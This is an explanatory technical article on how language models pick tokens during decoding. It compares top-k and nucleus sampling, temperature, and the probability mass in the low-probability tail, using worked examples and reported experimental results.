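# Top-k and nucleus sampling: fixed cutoffs in language-model decoding and the problem of the low-probability tail

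## How a language model chooses the next token

Top-k sampling and nucleus sampling are two rules for generating text with a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Software then picks one continuation after another, a stage researchers call decoding. Top-k sampling draws at random from a fixed number of the most probable candidates. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws at random from the smallest set of most probable candidates whose probabilities sum to at least a fixed share. Both rules discard the remaining candidates. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes random sampling with a nucleus cutoff as the norm in conversational systems, so what these rules discard matters for much of the text that people now read.

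### Tokens and vocabulary

The candidates are tokens, which are words or parts of words. No list of whole words is ever complete, because new words keep appearing however much text one collects, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*. Most models therefore use a fixed list that includes word fragments, which software can combine to form any word.

Byte-pair encoding, one of the two common ways to build that list, starts from single characters. It repeatedly finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text and merges them into a new unit. Jurafsky and Martin run it on the toy corpus "set new new renew reset renew". The first merge joins n and e, the second joins ne and w, and two merges later the list contains the prefix re-. After tens of thousands of merges on real text, most English words are single tokens and rarer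 ones split into several.

The vocabulary size is the number of candidate tokens at each step. *The Life of a Token* (2026) says it usually ranges from tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has about 50,000 tokens according to *AdaptBPE* (2026). Recent vocabularies are three to five times as large. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 151,643 tokens for Qwen3, about 200,000 each for Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3. One token covers roughly four bytes of English, so a 2,000-character answer takes about 500 choices, each from a vocabulary of this size.

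### From scores to probabilities

At each step the neural network outputs one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can be positive or negative, and only the differences between them matter: adding 5 to every logit would change nothing. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1:

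$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In a newer draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) calculate the probabilities for the token after "So long and thanks for", using a vocabulary of only four tokens. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" give a next-token distribution of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

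Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, because no power of *e* equals zero. This includes tokens that would make the sentence nonsensical. A token's probability becomes zero only if the decoder sets it to zero, which is called truncation.

To generate text, the network computes a distribution for the text so far, the decoder picks a token, and software appends that token to the text. These steps repeat until the decoder picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. For example, if the decoder picks "all" after "So long and thanks for", the network next computes a distribution for "So long and thanks for all", in which "the" is the most probable token. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Earlier choices are never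 revised, so an odd token remains in the input for every later step.

### Temperature

The decoder can reshape the distribution before it picks anything. The usual means is temperature, a positive number *T* that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}$$

Take a vocabulary of three tokens to follow "The soup was", with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
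|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| cold | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| green | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

At *T* = 1, the model's distribution is unchanged. Lowering *T* to 0.5 doubles the gaps between logits, which makes "hot" about 55 times as probable as "green", up from about 7 times. Raising *T* to 2 reduces the ratio to 2.7. As *T* approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as *T* grows very large, the probability of each of the three tokens approaches one third.

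At every temperature in between, the tokens keep the same ranking and none drops to zero probability. A low temperature therefore makes "green" rare, but only truncation can rule it out. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) describes temperature as changing how aggressively the decoder explores the model's knowledge, without changing the knowledge itself.

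Recommended temperatures differ between models. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) lists 0.6 for Qwen3-4B and for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b. Aboulalaâ notes that several frontier models now accept only the default setting, so the provider controls it rather than the user.

### Entropy, log loss and perplexity

Sharp and flat are loose words, and entropy gives them a number. It is the average of $\log_2(1/p)$ over the distribution, with each token weighted by its own probability:

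$$H = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(v)}$$

Entropy is measured here in bits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a peaked distribution in which "Paris" has probability 0.92 after "The capital of France is". Suppose that eight other tokens share the remaining 0.08 equally. "Paris" contributes 0.92 × 0.12 = 0.11 bits to the entropy and the other eight contribute 8 × 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.53 bits, for a total of 0.64. If the same nine tokens were equally probable, the entropy would be $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 1.6 in the first case and 9 in the second.

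Entropy also depends on how thinly the remaining probability is spread, so two distributions that give the same top token the same probability can have quite different entropies. If "Paris" stays at 0.92 but the other 0.08 is divided evenly among 50,000 tokens instead of eight, the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.65 bits.

Unlike entropy, which describes a distribution by itself, log loss compares the model with real text. It is the average of $\log(1/p)$ over the tokens that actually came next, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each one. In bits, a token with probability 1/2 has a loss of 1, and a token with probability 1/1000 has a loss of about 10. Training a model to predict text means adjusting it to make this average as low as possible. If the model gave zero probability to a token that people do write, the loss would be infinite.

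Perplexity expresses the same average loss as a number of options, calculated by raising 2 to the power of the loss when the loss is in bits. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, reports a perplexity of 12.38 for human-written web text under GPT-2 Large. This is an average over steps that vary widely, from those with one sensible continuation to those with hundreds.

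### Always the top token, or any token at all

Greedy decoding, the simplest method, takes the most probable token at every step. It involves no randomness, so the same model and prompt give the same text each time.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable sequence because it considers only one token at a time. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the best follow-up to A has probability 0.3 while the best follow-up to B has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a pair with probability 0.18, although the best pair starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search extends greedy decoding by keeping several partial texts at once (the number is the beam width). It extends each by one token, adds up the log probabilities, and keeps the texts with the highest totals. With a width of two, it keeps both A and B after the first step and so finds the more probable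 pair. Each extra token lowers the sum, which would favour short texts, so implementations usually divide the score by a power of the length.

Beam search finds more probable text, but for long free continuations from GPT-2, more probable text was not better. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. Repetition set in for 74% of the greedy continuations and 29% of those from a beam of width 16, compared with 0.3% of the human texts. They also found a feedback loop behind the repetition, in which a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. GPT-2 is small by present standards and was trained only to predict text, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. But Jurafsky and Martin still give generic, repetitive output as the reason that practitioners avoid greedy decoding with large models.

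At the other extreme, the decoder samples from the full distribution, picking each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a random point on a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The most probable token has the longest piece, but the dart often lands elsewhere. Full sampling therefore almost never reproduces the greedy text. If the top token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, for example, the chance of drawing it every time is 0.45¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,900.

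Full sampling is also the only one of these procedures that reproduces the model's own distribution over whole texts. If a continuation is right in 45% of such contexts, writing it 45% of the time matches the language, while writing it every time over-represents it. But full sampling also keeps the many tokens with tiny probabilities, which together turn up often enough to produce strange sentences.

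The argument for matching the model's probabilities assumes that variety is the aim, but variety doesn't help when a question has only one correct answer. If a model gives "408" a probability of 0.9 as the answer to 17 × 24, sampling in proportion to probability gives a wrong answer one time in ten, while greedy decoding gives the right one every time.

### Open-ended and constrained tasks

Holtzman and colleagues distinguish directed generation from open-ended generation by how much the input determines the output. In directed generation, such as translation, summarisation and turning data into text, the output is a constrained transformation of the input. In open-ended generation, such as writing a story or continuing a passage, the context rules some things out but leaves a great deal of freedom. They place goal-oriented dialogue somewhere between the two. Beam search works well for translation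 because the source sentence constrains the output, which leaves less room for bland or repetitive text. However, the paper cites reports that very wide beams make translations worse.

The distinction is between tasks, but a decoder works one step at a time. Zettlemoyer, in *Natural Language Generation*, a University of Washington lecture, uses a Korean New Year greeting to show that translation has little diversity in its outputs. The three reference translations are "Happy new year!", "Wish you a great year ahead!" and "Have a prosperous new year!" They mean nearly the same thing but begin with different words. A good model should therefore spread its probability over several words at the first step and concentrate it soon after, because few continuations are likely after "Happy new". Stories also have both kinds of step, since an author can choose almost any name when introducing a character,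 but the name is fixed after that.

The next-token distribution can be flat at some steps even when the task nearly determines the output, and it is peaked at many steps even when the task is open-ended. Greedy decoding always takes the single most likely token, while full sampling always draws from the entire vocabulary. Truncation falls between the two, and the decoder selects which tokens can be sampled at each step.

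## What top-k and nucleus sampling keep and discard

Top-k and nucleus sampling follow the same procedure and differ in a single step. Once the network has produced a next-token distribution, the decoder does the following:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Cut the list. Top-k sampling keeps the first *k* tokens. Nucleus sampling adds up the probabilities from the top and stops at the token that brings the total to at least *p*. It keeps that token and everything above it.
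3. Renormalise: set every other token to zero and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Draw one token at random from the result.

In the four-token distribution for "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". With *k* = 2, top-k sampling keeps "all" and "the" and divides their probabilities by their sum, 0.77, which gives 0.57 and 0.43. With *p* = 0.9, the running total first passes the cutoff at the third token, where it reaches 0.92, so nucleus sampling keeps three tokens and drops "that". Dividing by 0.92 gives new probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

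Holtzman and colleagues define the two candidate pools as sets. The top-k pool is the set of *k* tokens with the largest total probability. The nucleus is the smallest set *S* of tokens that satisfies

$$\sum_{v \in S} p(v) \ge p$$

Here *p* alone is the threshold that the user sets, and $p(v)$ is the probability of token *v*. If *m* is the total probability of the tokens in the pool, both rules then sample from

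$$q(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/m & \text{if } v \text{ is in the pool} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The definition of the nucleus leaves two small ambiguities. First, more than one set can be the smallest. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.7, the top token reaches the threshold when paired with either of the others. Sorting the tokens by probability resolves this by keeping the more probable pair. Second, the result can depend on whether the total must reach *p* or exceed it. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives an example in which tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5. A and B total exactly 0.5, so C is excluded, but a rule that required more than 0.5 would include it.

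Both rules range from greedy decoding to full sampling. Top-k sampling is greedy at *k* = 1, and nucleus sampling is greedy at any step where the top token's probability alone reaches *p*. Setting *k* to the vocabulary size, or *p* to 1, removes the cutoff. Both rules always keep at least the top token, even when *p* is tiny.

Renormalisation is equivalent to drawing from the full distribution and redrawing whenever the token falls outside the pool. Each surviving token therefore receives a share of the discarded probability in proportion to the probability it already had. The documentation of vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, describes an optional faster routine that redraws in this way to avoid sorting the whole vocabulary. The routine gives each token the same probability as sorting the vocabulary and cutting off the tail.

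### Where the rules came from

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used top-k sampling to generate stories in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*. They had collected 303,358 stories that Reddit users wrote in response to short prompts. At each step, their decoder sampled from the 10 most likely words in a vocabulary of 104,960. They found this much more effective than beam search, which produced short, generic sentences and phrases common in the training set. They rejected completely random sampling because it could introduce very unlikely words. They also tuned a second setting, the temperature, for each model. *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation* (2019) credits the method to the 2018 paper and also uses *k* = 10, with a temperature of 0.8.

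The more familiar value, k = 40, comes from OpenAI's researchers, who used it to generate prompted text with GPT-2. *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) adopts it for that reason. It also attributes 40 to Fan and colleagues, but their paper gives 10.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling in 2019 as a correction to top-k sampling. They agreed that the decoder should cut the tail, and they reported that top-k text was considerably better than text from beam search or from sampling the full distribution. But they objected to keeping the same number of tokens at every step, because tens or hundreds of tokens are reasonable at some steps, while one or a handful hold most of the probability at others. In nucleus sampling, the shape of the distribution determines the size of the pool, which they found tends to range from one token to about a thousand.

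### A fixed count or a fixed share

Nucleus sampling is a static rule, since the user chooses *p* once and the decoder applies it at every step of every task. Holtzman and colleagues describe the nucleus as dynamic because the number of tokens in it varies. At *p* = 0.95, the decoder may discard up to 5% of the probability at any step, whether a story is introducing a new character or a calculation is reaching its last digit. The threshold does not depend on what the discarded tokens are or how serious a mistake at that step would be.

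The fixed share *p* is a minimum. The decoder keeps whole tokens, so the kept probability *m* can exceed *p*, but by less than the probability of the last token admitted. If one token has probability 0.99, nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95 keeps 0.99. If the tokens near the threshold have tiny probabilities, it keeps almost exactly 0.95.

Top-k sampling fixes the number of tokens kept, but their total probability can vary widely from step to step. With 40 tokens out of 50,000, it can be anywhere from 0.0008, if all tokens are equally likely, to nearly 1. This may be why *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* found that story quality seemed to follow *p* more closely than *k*, although that finding came from the researchers' own reading of the stories, not a measured comparison.

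### Three distributions over 50,000 tokens

Three invented distributions make the difference concrete. Each covers a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's.

| Distribution | Most probable tokens | All other tokens | Pool at top-p 0.95 | Pool at top-k 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAKED | 1 at 0.96, 3 at 0.01 | 49,996 sharing 0.01 | 1 | 40 |
| MIDDLING | 1 at 0.80, 4 at 0.02 | 49,995 sharing 0.12 | about 29,170 | 40 |
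| FLAT | 1,000 at 0.00098 | 49,000 sharing 0.02 | 970 | 40 |

In PEAKED, the top token alone has a probability above 0.95. In FLAT, each of the leading tokens has a probability of 0.00098, so it takes 970 of them to reach 0.95 (0.95 / 0.00098 ≈ 969.4).

MIDDLING has by far the largest nucleus, even though its top token has a probability of 80%. Its five leading tokens add up to 0.88, which is 0.07 short of the 0.95 threshold. Each remaining token adds only 0.0000024, so the decoder must include more than 29,000 of them to reach it. The size of the nucleus depends heavily on the threshold. At *p* = 0.88, the MIDDLING nucleus would contain 5 tokens, and at 0.90 it would contain about 8,340. PEAKED has a similar jump at a higher threshold, from 4 tokens at *p* = 0.99 to about 25,000 at 0.995.

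The equal shares in these tails are a simplification. Real tails decay, so the sixth most probable token is usually far more probable than the thirty-thousandth. If the 0.12 in MIDDLING's tail is instead divided in proportion to 1/rank, the token ranked 1,000th gets a tenth of what the 100th gets. The nucleus at 0.95 then shrinks from about 29,170 tokens to about 1,120, near the top of the range that Holtzman and colleagues report. The figure of 29,170 illustrates what happens when the threshold lands inside a long tail and is not an estimate of a typical pool.

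For top-k sampling, the flat tails mislead in the opposite direction, by understating how often the decoder draws a tail token. The 40 tokens kept from PEAKED include 36 from its tail, with a combined probability of 7 in a million. If the tail decayed as 1/rank, those 36 would be the most probable tail tokens, and the decoder would draw one of them about once in 420 steps. Whether such pools are too large or too small depends on which tokens are acceptable, a question taken up in a later section.

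Flat tails also create ties, which the definition of top-k sampling doesn't resolve. The table assumes the decoder breaks ties arbitrarily and keeps exactly 40 tokens. But vLLM's standard code removes only tokens that score strictly below the 40th, so it would keep all 50,000 tokens of PEAKED and MIDDLING and 1,000 tokens of FLAT. Ties on this scale come from the invented numbers in these examples.

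### What renormalisation does to the survivors

When the decoder discards any probability, it divides the probability of each remaining token by *m*, the total probability of the tokens it kept. Since *m* is below 1, every remaining token becomes more likely than it was in the model's original distribution, including any from the tail. All of these probabilities increase by the same factor, 1/*m*.

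| Distribution | Kept at top-p 0.95 | Multiplier | Kept at top-k 40 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAKED | 0.960 | 1.04 | 0.990 | 1.01 |
| MIDDLING | 0.950 | 1.05 | 0.880 | 1.14 |
| FLAT | 0.951 | 1.05 | 0.039 | 25.5 |

Nucleus sampling never multiplies a probability by more than 1/*p*, which is about 1.053 when *p* is 0.95. Top-k sampling has no comparable limit. In FLAT, each of the 40 tokens kept rises from 0.00098 to 0.025, while 960 tokens with the same original probability drop to zero. Holtzman and colleagues also note that the scaling factor can vary wildly from step to step under top-k sampling but not under their own method, nucleus sampling.

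Truncation can make each surviving tail token more likely while making the tail as a whole less likely. In MIDDLING, full sampling draws a tail token 12% of the time. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps more than half of the tail tokens and makes each one 5% more likely, but the chance of drawing one falls to 7.4%. Top-k sampling at 40 keeps only 35 of them, and the chance falls to about 1 in 10,500.

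Renormalisation preserves the relative probabilities of the kept tokens within one step, but it can change the relative probabilities of longer texts, because the multiplier at each step depends on the tokens already chosen. Suppose the model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, with FLAT as the distribution after A and PEAKED as the distribution after B. The model makes B followed by its top token 980 times as probable as A followed by any particular one of the 1,000 leading tokens. For the tokens it keeps, nucleus sampling at 0.95 lowers that ratio only to 970, while top-k sampling at 40 lowers it to 39. Top-k sampling therefore makes particular texts that pass through flat steps relatively more probable, provided that they stay among the top 40, and rules out many others that were equally probable under the model.

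### Using both rules at once

Software often lets users set *k* and *p* together. vLLM applies top-k first, rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities to sum to 1, and then applies top-p. Because rescaling raises those probabilities, the nucleus may reach *p* with fewer tokens, so the combination can discard tokens that both cutoffs would have kept if applied separately.

In MIDDLING, for example, top-k at 40 keeps a total probability of 0.88, and renormalisation raises the top token from 0.80 to 0.91 and each of the next four from 0.02 to 0.023. The top token and two of those four now add up to 0.954, which meets the nucleus cutoff, so the final pool contains three tokens. Either rule alone would have kept at least 40. The other two tokens at 0.02 are discarded, although they had the same probability as the two that stayed.

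Measured against the original distribution, the threshold has fallen from *p* to *p* times the share of probability that top-k kept. For MIDDLING, this is 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.836. Applying the rules in the opposite order would have given a different result, because the nucleus would have contained about 29,170 tokens and top-k would then have cut it to 40.

The combined rule leaves 1 token in PEAKED and 38 in FLAT. In FLAT, top-k first discards 960 of the 1,000 leading tokens. The remaining 40 are equally likely, with a renormalized probability of 0.025 each, so the nucleus rule keeps 38 to reach 0.95 and removes only two. Setting both parameters therefore loses much of the flexibility that the nucleus was meant to provide, because the pool can shrink at peaked steps but can't grow past *k* at flat ones.

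### Temperature before or after the cut

Temperature does not change the ranking of tokens, so top-k sampling used alone keeps the same *k* tokens, with the same final probabilities, whether temperature is applied before or after truncation. Nucleus sampling depends on the probabilities themselves, so applying temperature first can change which tokens it keeps.

In the earlier soup example, "hot", "cold" and "green" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. The threshold here is *p* = 0.9.

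| Temperature | Temperature first, then top-p | Top-p first, then temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | hot 1.00 | hot 0.92, cold 0.08 |
| 1 | hot 0.73, cold 0.27 | hot 0.73, cold 0.27 |
| 2 | hot 0.51, cold 0.31, green 0.19 | hot 0.62, cold 0.38 |

If the cut comes first, only "hot" and "cold" remain, because their original probabilities add up to 0.91. Temperature then changes just the balance between them. If temperature comes first, a value of 2 flattens the distribution until "hot" and "cold" total 0.81, so "green" also stays in the pool, with a 19% chance of being chosen. A temperature of 0.4 sharpens the distribution until "hot" passes 0.9 alone, so "cold" is cut.

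The gap can be far wider with a full vocabulary. Applying a temperature of 0.8 to MIDDLING first raises its top token's probability from 0.80 to 0.956, so a top-p cut at 0.95 then keeps only that token. If the cut comes first, about 29,170 tokens stay in the pool, although the lower temperature then reduces the chance of drawing one from the tail to about 0.35%. The order has the opposite effect on PEAKED at a temperature of 1.2. Applying temperature first lowers the top token's probability to 0.83 and expands the nucleus from 1 token to about 27,800, while cutting first keeps it at 1. The flat tails exaggerate these counts but don't affect the direction of the change.

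### What common software does by default

Accounts of decoding differ on which order is standard, and documentation shows that programs use different orders. vLLM applies temperature first, then top-k and top-p, and then draws a token. The documentation page *Sampling parameters* lists the same order for another engine. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own computer, by default applies top-k before top-p and temperature last, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual page. Users can change this order with a command-line option.

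Google Cloud's example is also worded as if temperature comes after the cut, since C is already out when the model chooses between A and B "by using temperature". But the example is an explanation for users, so it is weaker evidence about the code than an explicit list of steps. Hugging Face's *Generation* page, the reference for the company's transformers library, describes each parameter separately and doesn't give their order.

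The default values differ as well. The last column applies them to MIDDLING, with sampling switched on and ties broken arbitrarily.

| Software | Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Pool for MIDDLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face transformers | 1.0 | 50 | 1.0 (off) | 50 |
| vLLM 0.19.0 | 1.0 | 0 (off) | 1.0 (off) | 50,000 |
| llama.cpp | 0.8 | 40 | 0.95 | 1 |

llama.cpp gets down to a single token because it also has min-p switched on at 0.05, a rule that drops any token less than 5% as probable as the top one. In MIDDLING, the runners-up are only 2.5% as probable. Hugging Face's library samples only if the user turns sampling on, and otherwise decodes greedily. vLLM treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding and switches the truncation rules off in that case.

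These are the programs' own defaults, and a model can come with a configuration file that replaces them. For Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025) lists a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 from that file, but no top-k value. Sampling from this model through transformers with unchanged settings would therefore apply Hugging Face's top-k of 50 as well as the developer's top-p of 0.9. Reporting only the temperature and *p* of such a run would omit the top-k cutoff.

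## How much probability lies in the tail

The tokens that a cutoff removes usually have tiny probabilities individually, but there can be tens of thousands of them, so their total probability can be substantial. If 50,000 tokens each have a probability of one in a million, their probabilities add up to 5%, and sampling without a cutoff draws one of them about once in 20 steps.

These many improbable tokens form the tail of the distribution, and the sum of their probabilities is the tail mass. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, define it as whatever a chosen set of top tokens leaves over. If *S* is that set, then

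$$\text{tail mass} = 1 - \sum_{v \in S} p(v)$$

Tail mass also equals the number of tail tokens times their average probability, so a larger vocabulary needs a lower average to keep the same total. To hold the tail to 1%, 50,000 tail tokens must average no more than one in 5 million. For Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the limit is about one in 26 million. Aboulalaâ assumes, without measuring it, that the tail holds "typically a few percent" and uses 3% in a worked example.

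### Where the tail begins

The formula gives a number only once someone has chosen *S*, and the distribution provides little basis for that choice. In *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, Hu and Tang (2026) examined how probability falls with rank in Llama 3.1, a Meta model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and found three regions. The top five or so tokens usually have probabilities of at least 0.01, often followed by a steep drop. From rank 6 to rank 100,000, probability falls roughly as a power of the rank. Beyond that, it quickly drops towards zero.

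In more than 100,000 distributions computed on Wikipedia articles, the exponent of this power law clustered around 1.8. Doubling the rank therefore divides the probability by about 3.5, whether from rank 40 to 80 or from 10,000 to 20,000. No break between these ranks marks the start of a tail. Hu and Tang use "tail" only for ranks above 100,000, whereas top-k sampling with k = 40 discards every token from rank 41 onward.

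The rules can place their cutoffs far apart, as an idealised curve shows. Suppose the power law held for every token in a vocabulary of 128,256. The top token would have a probability of 0.53, and three common settings would place the cutoff as follows.

| Rule | Tokens kept | Tail mass |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p 0.05 | 5 | 17% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 25 | 5.0% |
| Top-k 40 | 40 | 3.4% |

A larger *k* shrinks the tail only gradually. Keeping 80 tokens leaves 2.0% of the probability in the tail, and keeping 160 leaves 1.1%. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) lists other rules, including one that uses the spread of the logits and another that uses a share of the entropy.

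Temperature changes the probability in the tail even when the cutoff is fixed. On the same curve, the probability outside the top 40 tokens is 0.5% at temperature 0.8, 3.4% at 1 and 12% at 1.2. The nucleus at *p* = 0.95 grows from 25 tokens at temperature 1 to about 216 at 1.2.

*Qrita* (Park, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes the logits of most of the vocabulary as bell-shaped noise, with a small group of likely tokens standing out above it. The paper uses this pattern to speed up vLLM's sampler, which first sets aside most of the noise and then searches the remaining tokens for the exact cutoff. Although the pattern seems to imply a natural boundary, the user's setting still determines where the tail begins, because the sampler picks a different threshold for each *k* or *p* and adds a safety margin.

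### The founding experiment

The case for cutting the tail rests largely on the 2019 paper by Holtzman and colleagues. They argued that text from full sampling becomes incoherent because the model gives too much total probability to tens of thousands of improbable tokens. They compared human writing with text generated by different decoding methods, but did not measure the total probability in the tail.

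The set-up was the same as for the repetition figures given earlier. GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, continued web documents for up to 200 tokens. For each method, it generated 5,000 passages, each from an opening of at most 40 tokens that was not in its training set.

| Text | Perplexity | Repetition | Self-BLEU | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
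| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 | – |
| Full sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9, no cutoff | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Top-k 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Top-k 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 | 0.97 |

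The repetition column gives the share of passages that end with a phrase repeated at least three times. Self-BLEU measures how much the generated texts overlap with one another, so a lower score means more variety. HUSE combines a statistical test with human judgement.

Holtzman and colleagues measured the perplexity of all the texts, human and generated, under GPT-2 Large. They argued that good output should match the human perplexity of 12.38 rather than have the lowest perplexity possible. This is sound because, if a model's distribution were identical to that of human writing, its samples would have the same perplexity as human texts on average.

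Text from full sampling has a perplexity of 22.73, which is about 0.88 bits more surprise per token than human text. Top-k sampling with k = 40 gives 0.85 bits less than human text. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 comes within 0.09 bits of human text, and top-k with k = 640 comes within 0.16.

The gap for full sampling shows a mismatch between the model and human writing, but it doesn't by itself show that the tail is the cause. One odd token also makes the text after it harder to predict (covered in a later section). The other automatic measures show little problem. Full sampling repeats itself about as rarely as people do, and its Self-BLEU score is close to the human one. Holtzman and colleagues found that it slightly overused rare words. In one example, it invented the word "umidauda", apparently as the name of a bird species.

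Sampling can also match the perplexity of human text, about 12.38, without a cutoff. Temperature 0.9 gives a perplexity of 10.25 and temperature 1 gives 22.73, so some value in between would match it with every token still available. Holtzman and colleagues accepted that temperature and top-k could both match the human figure, but reported that the resulting text had problems with coherence, which human readers were needed to judge.

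### What HUSE measures

HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) measures how well a classifier can separate human texts from generated ones using each text's probability under the language model and people's ratings of how typical it seems. A score near 1 means that the classifier does little better than guessing, and a score near 0 means that it separates the texts almost perfectly. The classifier can therefore detect repetitive text by its probability, even if readers accept it, and incoherent text by its ratings. For each method, Holtzman and colleagues collected 20 ratings for each of 200 texts.

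At first, top-k and nucleus sampling both scored nearly zero because of truncation, although people preferred their output. Human writers sometimes choose tokens outside the pool, and a single such token gives the entire text a probability of zero under the truncated distribution. The classifier can then identify the text as human. If a cutoff excluded one in 20 of the tokens that people write, and these exclusions were independent, only about one in 28,000 human passages of 200 tokens would contain no excluded tokens.

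Under strict truncation, zero probabilities affect the score more than the quality of the text does. To get usable scores, Holtzman and colleagues generated the text for this test from a mixture that gave the truncated distribution a weight of 90% and the full distribution a weight of 10%. For the nucleus at 0.95, the decoder therefore drew a token from outside the pool in at most 0.5% of steps, or about one token in a 200-token passage. The published scores of 0.97 for the nucleus and 0.94 for top-k at 640 are for these softened versions of the two rules.

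The experiment gives good evidence that cutting off the tail improved long continuations from GPT-2 Large, but weaker evidence that the nucleus was the best way to cut it. Holtzman and colleagues tried many parameter values and put selected ones in the main comparison. A *k* of 640 did almost as well as the nucleus on every measure, and with 200 rated texts per method, a difference of 0.03 in HUSE could easily be chance. Holtzman and colleagues objected that such a large *k* makes the output's probability vary more and can let in incoherent text, but they based the second claim on reading examples.

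Top-k performed poorly mainly at *k* = 40, a common setting at the time. Values of *k* above 100 were rare in practice. Whether the findings extend beyond GPT-2 Large depends partly on how much probability newer models assign to the tail.

### Tail mass in newer models

Khanbayov and Kurban measured the probability in the tail while studying distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger one. To save space, developers often store only the larger model's top *k* probabilities at each position, so the size of the remainder matters. At 65,408 positions in training text, Khanbayov and Kurban computed the full distribution for each of five models and added up the probability outside the top 64 tokens and outside the top 1,024. Entropy in the table below is in bits.

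| Model | Vocabulary | Mean entropy | Outside top 64, mean | Outside top 1,024, mean | Outside top 1,024, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 262,000 | 5.2 | 15.1% | 2.01% | 1.21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128,000 | 3.3 | 6.4% | 0.97% | 0.24% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 49,000 | 3.2 | 6.1% | 0.87% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 152,000 | 2.4 | 3.6% | 0.70% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-4B | 152,000 | 2.2 | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0.04% |

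Aboulalaâ's figure of 3% is therefore reasonable for Qwen3-4B with the cutoff at rank 64. At the same cutoff, it is only a fifth of the value for Gemma-3-4B, and with the cutoff at rank 1,024 it is too high for every model.

In all five models, the 960 tokens from rank 65 to rank 1,024 hold at least 80% of the probability outside the top 64. In Gemma-3-4B, the roughly 261,000 tokens beyond rank 1,024 share about 2% of the total probability. Each has an average probability of one in 13 million, but full sampling would still draw one of them about once in 50 steps.

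Across the five models in the table, tail mass follows entropy more closely than vocabulary size. SmolLM2's vocabulary is less than half the size of Llama-3.2-3B's, but the two models have nearly the same tail mass. The two Qwen3 models have vocabularies three times the size of SmolLM2's and less tail mass. Because the five models also differ in size and training, we can't tell from the table what effect vocabulary size has on its own.

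Tail probability is distributed unevenly across positions. For Qwen3-4B, the mean probability outside the top 1,024 tokens is about 14 times the median. A typical position has almost no probability there, and a minority of positions account for most of the total, so the average tail mass is a poor guide to the risk at any single step.

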